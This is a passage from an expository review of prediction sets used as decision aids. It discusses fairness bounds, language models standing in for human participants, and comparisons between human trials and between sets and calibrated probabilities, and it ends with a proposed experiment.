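The first part comes from differences in set size between labels in the same cluster. Suppose painters and photographers share a cluster, but painters get longer sets. If one gender has more painters, its sets will be longer on average. This part stays small when the labels in each cluster have similar set sizes.

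The second part concerns differences between clusters. If one cluster has much longer sets than another, a group with more of its members in that cluster will have longer sets. The third part is the difference that remains within a label, for example when female painters get longer sets than male painters.

In symbols, the bound is:

size difference ≤ max_k ε(k,a) + [max_k μ(k,a) − min_k μ(k,a)] + |Σ_y P(y|b) × (r(y,a) − r(y,b))|

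Here r(y,a) is the average set size for members of group a whose correct label is y, and μ(k,a) is the average for those whose correct label is in cluster k. ε(k,a) is the gap between the largest and smallest r(y,a) across the labels in cluster k. P(y|b) is the share of group b whose correct label is y.

Increasing the number of clusters, K, reduces the first part but increases the second. With one cluster, which gives marginal sets, the second part is zero, but very different labels share a threshold. With one cluster per label, the first part is zero, but rare labels have unreliable thresholds and may get very long sets. Liu and colleagues argue that group calibration can also increase the third part, because it applies different thresholds to women and men with the same occupation.

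The bound explains where a difference can come from, but it doesn't prove that label clustering makes the difference smaller. The inequality holds for any method because its proof only rearranges averages. In the voice data, the researchers had balanced the recordings so that women and men expressed the same mix of emotions. The actual difference therefore comes entirely from the third part.

The experiments are more direct evidence. Over ten random splits of the data, two clusters gave the smallest size gap on both biographies and voices, and the gap was much larger with one cluster. On a single split of the biographies, Liu and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o mini's gains followed the same pattern. These are six of the ten settings they tried:

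| Number of clusters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size gap (labels) | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.053 | 0.057 |
| Excess ratio | 6.9% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 3.1% |

The setting with two clusters had the smallest size gap but the second-highest excess ratio of the ten settings. The setting with seven clusters had a slightly larger size gap than the setting with one, but a much lower excess ratio. Across all ten settings, the correlation between the two measures is only about 0.09. Liu and colleagues recommend using the size gap to narrow down the number of clusters before testing the gains. That may work for ruling out settings with large gaps, but among gaps this small, the size gap seems to predict almost nothing.

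### How a model differs from a participant

Liu and colleagues count it as an advantage that language models don't tire or learn during an experiment, since fatigue and learning add noise. But both also affect how people use sets. A tired person may skim a list of five labels, which is one reason to expect short sets to help. People in the 2025 trial could learn from feedback when to distrust the suggestions, whereas the models answered each case independently.

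Asking GPT-4o mini the same question eight times is also different from asking eight people, because the repeated answers mainly show how that one model behaves. The 50 participants in each arm of the trial differed in skill and in how they used the sets, so their results provide some evidence about other people.

Models also relied on the sets slightly more than people did. With marginal sets, GPT-4o mini chose from the set for 95% of women's biographies and 98% of men's, compared with 92% and 94% when people chose. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that more capable models followed the sets even more closely. On voices, the model was never right when it answered outside the set, and 42% of those answers weren't among the eight emotions.

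The voice model was a poor substitute for a human listener. It recognised 21% of the emotions without help and 44% with marginal sets, while the classifier that produced the sets was right 70% of the time. Given the sets' coverage and average size, picking a label at random from each set would have been right at least 41% of the time. The study's largest excess ratios come from this task, so they mostly reflect the sets and little of the model's own judgment.

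The choice of model matters a great deal as well. Liu and colleagues repeated the biography task with Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model that was right 67.5% of the time without sets:

| Sets, biographies | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 6.9% | 50.0% |
| Group-calibrated | 8.1% | 66.3% |
| Label-clustered | 1.6% | 36.0% |
| Group-clustered | 12.5% | 59.3% |
| Backward | 0.3% | 36.2% |

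Label-clustered and backward sets ranked lowest with both models, and the two group-based methods ranked highest, which supports using models to compare methods. But the excess ratios are at least four times as high with Llama as with the other model, and the human results of 12% and 33% fall between the two. A designer therefore can't use either model to predict how unequal the gains will be for people.

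Llama's results also show that the measure can mislead by counting unequal gains as unfair even when they bring the groups' accuracy closer together. Backward sets cut the gap between the model's accuracy on women's and men's biographies from 5.0 percentage points to 1.4, yet their excess ratio was 36%.

Other research on simulated participants gives similar reasons for caution. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found that models and people responded differently when small changes in wording greatly changed a question's meaning. Even CENTAUR, a model trained on people's responses in psychological studies, differed from people in this way. They recommend checking models against people in every new application. Liu and colleagues have done this for two methods on three tasks, but not for label-clustered, group-clustered or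 backward sets, and they have checked nothing on income.

*UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a study in which models responded differently to the same written instructions. Only one reproduced the expected result that a question's framing sways economists less than laypeople. The paper also cites work that uses language models to pilot experiments before people take part.

Liu and colleagues propose much the same role for their method, as a cheap first test of which designs deserve a trial with people. The method suits that purpose. Its results justify testing label-clustered sets on people and give further reason to doubt that equal coverage leads to equal gains. But confirming the advantage over marginal sets could be difficult. With 50 people per arm, the 2025 trial could reliably detect a ratio of about 1.44 between two genders' gains. The average excess ratios of 8.6% and 11.5% differ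 by a factor of only 1.03, and detecting a difference that small would take thousands of people per arm.

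## What the trials compared, and what their controls leave open

Whether sets "help" depends on what the other group saw. Sets can beat no help and still lose to a single label, and a trial without a single-label group would miss this. The main studies chose very different comparisons:

| Study | People | Labels | Arms | Scores or coverage shown | Feedback | Answers outside the set | Main result |
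|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbar and colleagues, 2022, first experiment | 30 | 100 | One label; conformal set | – | No | Yes | Equal accuracy, but too few people |
| Cresswell and colleagues, 2024 | 450 | 10 or 20 | No help; three labels; conformal set | Coverage | Correct answer | Yes | Conformal sets best in all three tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | 599 | 1,000 | No help; one label; ten labels; conformal set | Scores, except with sets | Running earnings | Yes | All displays helped; sets strongest on hard photographs |
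| Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023 | 2,751 | 16 | Strict sets; lenient sets | – | – | Lenient version only | Strict version more accurate |
| Forest-fire game, 2025 | 1,600 | All burning tiles | Free choice; narrowed choices | – | Fire spreads after each move | No | Score about 30% better |
| Tschandl and colleagues, 2020 | 302 | 7 | No help, then one of four displays | Probabilities, in one display | – | All labels on screen | Probabilities added 13 points |
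| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | 20 doctors | Open | Search; search plus AMIE | Explanations on request | – | Yes | Right diagnosis listed more often, but not ranked first more often |
| Hautz and colleagues, 2025 | 1,204 patients | Open | Usual care; diagnosis program | – | – | Yes | No clear difference |
| Age-and-gender trial, 2025 | 600 | 8, 10 or 20 | No help; average-k, marginal and group-calibrated sets | Coverage | Correct answer | Yes | Sets usually helped; unequal gains uncertain |
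| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Language models only | 8 to 20 | No set; five kinds of set | – | No | Yes | Gains least equal with group-based thresholds |

A dash marks a detail not used in the comparisons below. The studies differ in several columns at once, so a larger gain in one study doesn't mean that its display was better.

### What each control can answer

A trial can detect harm from a display only if it includes a group without help. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, people were far more accurate with sets than with ten labels on the hard corrupted photographs that had the longest sets. Unaided people did just as well as those shown sets, so the gap reflects harm from the ten-label lists rather than a benefit from the sets.

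What "no help" means for the control group also varies between studies. Online participants in control arms worked alone, while the doctors in the Swiss and AMIE trials could consult senior colleagues or search engines. A tool has less room to improve on a control group that already has good help.

For a hospital whose software already gives one answer, the natural comparison is between a set and a single label. Only Zhang and colleagues tested this with a useful number of people, and their sets lacked the scores that came with the single label. A cleaner trial would show scores in both arms or in neither. It would also analyze the cases whose sets hold several labels separately, because sets with only one label dilute any difference between the arms. If 56% of sets had one label, as with ordinary ImageNet photographs, a five-point gain on the remaining cases would shrink to about two points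 overall.

A fixed-length list of labels can be a weak or strong comparison, depending on its length. If sets beat three unranked labels, that doesn't show they would beat two ranked ones. The choice of cases matters as much. Across all the unaltered test photographs, Zhang and colleagues' ten-label lists contained the answer 98% of the time and their conformal sets 96%, so a random sample would have given the two nearly equal coverage. Their trial was a harder test of sets on ordinary photographs because it included more long sets than normal use would.

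If two displays contain the correct answer equally often, that is, have equal coverage, then coverage can't explain why people are more accurate with one of them. Cresswell and colleagues matched coverage closely. In the other trial, given the mix of photographs each person saw, ten-label lists contained the correct answer about 77% of the time and sets 95%. Yet people with sets were right only two percentage points more often, so most of the extra coverage did not lead to more correct answers.

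Matching coverage leaves the lengths unequal, because the RAPS method that Cresswell and colleagues used provably gives shorter sets on average than a fixed-length list with the same coverage.

A next step would be to compare sets of varying size with fixed-size lists of the same average length, which none of these trials did. In the age-and-gender trial, the average-k arm also used sets of varying size, and no arm used a fixed size. Comparing the two at equal average size would show which display makes better use of a given number of labels. It wouldn't isolate the value of length as a signal of uncertainty, because the varying sets would normally also have higher coverage.

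Even with equal coverage and the same average length, fixed and varying lists can lead to different accuracy without anyone treating a list's length as a signal. Suppose that every list contains the answer and that people must choose from it. They are right 100% of the time with one label, 90% with two and 86% with three. Showing one label half the time and three labels the other half then gives 93% accuracy, better than always showing two. If people are instead right 96% of the time with two labels, always showing two is better. Smaller sets are usually easier to use, as Straitouri and colleagues found, but the result of a trial that equalized average size would also depend on how steeply accuracy falls with each added label.

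Researchers could test whether people use a set's length as a sign of the model's confidence by giving one group conformal sets and another group lists with lengths drawn at random from the same mix. Sometimes both groups would see the same labels for the same photograph. Only the first group could take a short list as a sign of confidence, so a difference between the groups on those photographs would suggest that people use the signal. But the random lists would omit the correct answer more often, so people might trust them less in general, which could also explain the difference.

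Comparing people with the model alone shows whether the person added anything, and it requires only the model's score on the same cases. It doesn't show how well people used the sets. Ding and colleagues simulated two useful benchmarks for that, a perfect reader and a random guesser. They score both separately for each label, which can reveal failures on rare species that an average would hide. The perfect reader picks the right label whenever the set contains it, so its accuracy on a label equals the coverage for that label.

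Jessica Hullman has asked whether a coverage guarantee matters in practice, compared with a plain top-k list without one. No trial in the table showed people identical sets with and without the stated coverage. The most important missing comparison is between an arm shown sets and an arm shown a well-calibrated probability for each label.

### Why probabilities are the natural rival

Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often things happen. Among all cases for which the display gives a particular list of probabilities, each label is correct as often as its probability states. Hullman and colleagues argue that decision theory then defines the best use of the display. For each possible action, multiply the cost of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. In symbols, choose the action a with the lowest value of

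Σ_y p(y) × cost(a, y)

No other rule that uses only the display has a lower average loss. Hullman and colleagues find no equivalent rule for a prediction set, because the set doesn't show how likely each label is.

In an invented example, a model includes in its set every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. Needless antibiotics do two units of harm, and leaving a bacterial infection untreated does three.

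| Patient | Viral | Bacterial | Fungal | Set | Expected harm, antibiotics | Expected harm, waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 65% | 31% | 4% | Viral, bacterial | 1.38 | 0.93 | Wait |
| Second | 50% | 46% | 4% | Viral, bacterial | 1.08 | 1.38 | Antibiotics |

For the first patient, antibiotics have a 69% chance of being needless, so their expected harm is 2 × 0.69 = 1.38, compared with 3 × 0.31 = 0.93 for waiting. The two sets contain the same labels in the same order, so ranking the labels wouldn't help. A stronger guarantee wouldn't help either, because each set has exactly a 96% chance of containing the right diagnosis.

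The strategies that Hullman and colleagues describe lead to different choices here. A doctor who regards the labels in the set as equally likely puts the chance of a bacterial infection at 50% and prescribes antibiotics to both patients. Hullman and colleagues call this kind of reader uncertainty-suppressing, and Ding and colleagues call it a random guesser. A cautious doctor also treats both patients, because antibiotics cause at most two units of harm and waiting can cause three.

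A third doctor starts with a personal estimate of 70% viral, 20% bacterial and 10% fungal, and uses the set, at 95% coverage, only to adjust it. The adjusted estimate for a bacterial cause is 21%, so this doctor waits with both patients. The total expected harm is 2.46 units if both are treated and 2.31 if the doctor waits with both. A doctor who sees the probabilities can reduce it to 2.01.

The argument holds even if both mistakes are equally bad and the doctor only wants to name the right disease. Suppose the doctor notices a sign that isn't in the model's data and is 1.5 times as common in bacterial infections as in viral ones. If the sign is otherwise unrelated to the model's evidence, the doctor should multiply the bacterial figure by 1.5. For the first patient this gives 46.5 for bacterial against 65 for viral, so viral remains the better answer. For the second it gives 69 against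 50, so the answer changes to bacterial. Someone with evidence to add to the model's prediction therefore needs to know how strongly the model favors each label.

The loss is smaller for a person who cares only about accuracy and has no information to add to the model's. That person's best answer is the model's top label, which a ranked set shows.

Feedback could in principle teach people the probabilities that a set leaves out, by showing how often each label is correct when a particular set appears. They might learn fairly soon that single-label sets are usually right. But 20 labels allow 190 pairs, far too many to learn about in 100 trials.

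### Do people use sets better in practice?

A short list of answers could produce better decisions than a display of probabilities, even though the list is cruder. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that people may not use probabilities ideally, and Zhang and colleagues cite research in which people react too strongly or too weakly to information about uncertainty. A short list also requires less calculation, and the trial of strict and lenient sets suggested that removing wrong options can raise accuracy by itself.

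Zhang and colleagues' results on unaltered photographs are the closest test so far of whether people use sets better than calibrated probabilities, because the model's scores were well calibrated for photographs of that kind. People did slightly better with ten scored labels than with unscored sets, which doesn't support an advantage for sets. But the lists also differed in length, and the chosen photographs were harder for the model than usual, so the scores probably overstated its accuracy. People did better with sets on corrupted photographs, but the scores were unreliable there, so that result isn't evidence against calibrated probabilities.

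Participants' own accounts suggest that they used both displays crudely. Of the 35 people who saw ten labels and said they trusted the predictions, about 54% reported trusting high scores more, such as 50% or above. Of the 26 who saw sets and said they trusted the predictions, half focused on the top suggestions. Doctors in the skin-lesion study became more accurate when they saw seven probabilities, but that study did not test sets.

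Better probabilities may not always improve human judgment. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) split 300 people into three equal groups. One group saw probabilities from an overly conservative AI, and another saw probabilities from the same AI after recalibration. As the title states, the miscalibrated AI was the one that improved people's calibration. This may be because people tend to be overconfident and the conservative probabilities offset that. The finding is about how well people's stated confidence matches the facts, not about accuracy, and the trial didn't test sets. It is still a good reason to test calibrated probabilities on people before assuming they are the best display.

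### Learning and carry-over

People change as they use a display. They may learn when it tends to be wrong, start accepting everything or stop reading it. Wang and Baiocchi separate these changes from the direct effect of the aid by comparing people with different histories at the same point in a trial. These invented figures are for the 50th case:

| Help on cases 1 to 49 | Help on case 50 | Right on case 50 |
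|---|---|---|
| No | No | 70% |
| No | Yes | 75% |
| Yes | Yes | 78% |
| Yes | No | 73% |

The global effect is the difference in accuracy between always and never having help, here eight points. Five of those points are the immediate effect of getting help for the first time, and three are the habituation effect of being used to it. The skilling effect is the difference between the last row and the first. People who lose the display are still three points more accurate than people who never had it, so they have learned something that lasts. A negative skilling effect would mean that relying on the display had weakened their skills.

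A global effect close to zero can result from two large effects that offset each other. If the display helps at first but the benefit fades, people may be accepting what it shows too readily or ignoring it. Researchers can't tell which from the figures alone, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the participants.

Cresswell and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, gave each person one display throughout. This is a sound way to measure the global effect, but it can't separate the other three. Participants in the 2024 three-task trial also practised with their display before the test, so its results describe people who were already used to the sets.

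Looking for a trend within such a trial doesn't solve the problem. If the gap between two arms widened, the cause could be growing familiarity with the display, or people could be getting better at the task itself, so that they would make better use of the display even on first seeing it. Zhang and colleagues' statistical model allows the effect of each display to change over the 16 photographs, but their published estimates are for the average position in the sequence.

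Randomizing each case separately is riskier, and Wang and Baiocchi calculate the error for yes-or-no decisions with a single recommendation. Suppose long use makes people 20 percentage points more likely to agree with an algorithm that is right 80% of the time. If only half of the cases come with help, people develop half of this habit. Each extra agreement adds an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 correct answers, so a long trial understates the effect of constant help by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.20, or six percentage points. If people instead learn to agree 20 points more often when the algorithm is right and 20 points less often when it is wrong, the trial understates the effect by ten points. If they come to rely on the algorithm less after its mistakes, the trial overstates the effect.

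Of the 274 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review, 52 randomized individual decisions and 189 randomized the people who made them. Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" instead, in which some people always have help, some never do, and others start or stop at staggered times. This design lets researchers estimate all four effects without bias.

But fewer people contribute to each comparison in the new design, which makes the estimates noisier. In simulations where people became over-reliant, the design needed more than about 175 people to estimate the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomization if the habit was strong, and more than about 3,700 if it was weak. For a small trial that needs only the global effect, Wang and Baiocchi suggest keeping each person in one condition throughout.

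### A trial of sets against probabilities

Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing conformal sets with recalibrated scores in a top-k display. A fuller design would vary two things separately, the length of the list and whether it shows probabilities:

| | No probabilities | Calibrated probability beside each label |
|---|---|---|
| All ten labels | No help | Full probabilities |
| Labels in the conformal set | Set | Set with probabilities |

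The task could be naming occupations from short biographies, as in the age-and-gender trial. That trial's marginal sets averaged 1.7 labels at about 90% coverage, so a somewhat higher coverage target would bring the average to two. A fifth arm would then always show the model's top two labels, providing the missing comparison with a fixed list of the same average size. Every group except the unaided one would see labels in the model's order, and all participants could choose any of the ten labels. Researchers would use the same held-out cases to set the conformal threshold and recalibrate the probabilities, so that neither display benefited from better data.

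Each person would label 50 biographies, newly drawn from a large pool. A random half of each arm would see the correct answer after every case, and the other half would get no feedback, as often happens with doctors. The main outcome would be each person's accuracy over the 50 cases, and the main comparison would be between sets and full probabilities.

In the emotion task of the 2024 trial, people's accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine points. With a similar spread, a trial would need roughly 300 people per arm, or 1,500 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference. With 50 per arm, as in the earlier trial, the difference would have to be about five points for the same chance of detection.

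Accuracy alone wouldn't test the part of Hullman and colleagues' argument about costs, so after each answer participants could choose whether to bet on it, winning one penny if right and losing two if wrong. The bet makes money on average only when the chance of being right is above two thirds, so average winnings would show whether people can tell which of their answers are likely to be right.

Ten further cases would measure learning. In these cases, half of the people in the set and full-probability arms would lose their display, a third of the unaided group would get sets, and another third would get full probabilities. Comparing them with people whose condition stayed the same would give the immediate, habituation and skilling effects at one point in time, with far fewer schedules than a complete double wedge.

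If sets beat full probabilities and adding probabilities to the sets made no difference, the sets' advantage would probably come from the shorter list. If adding probabilities to the sets improved accuracy, designers would have good reason to show the probabilities.
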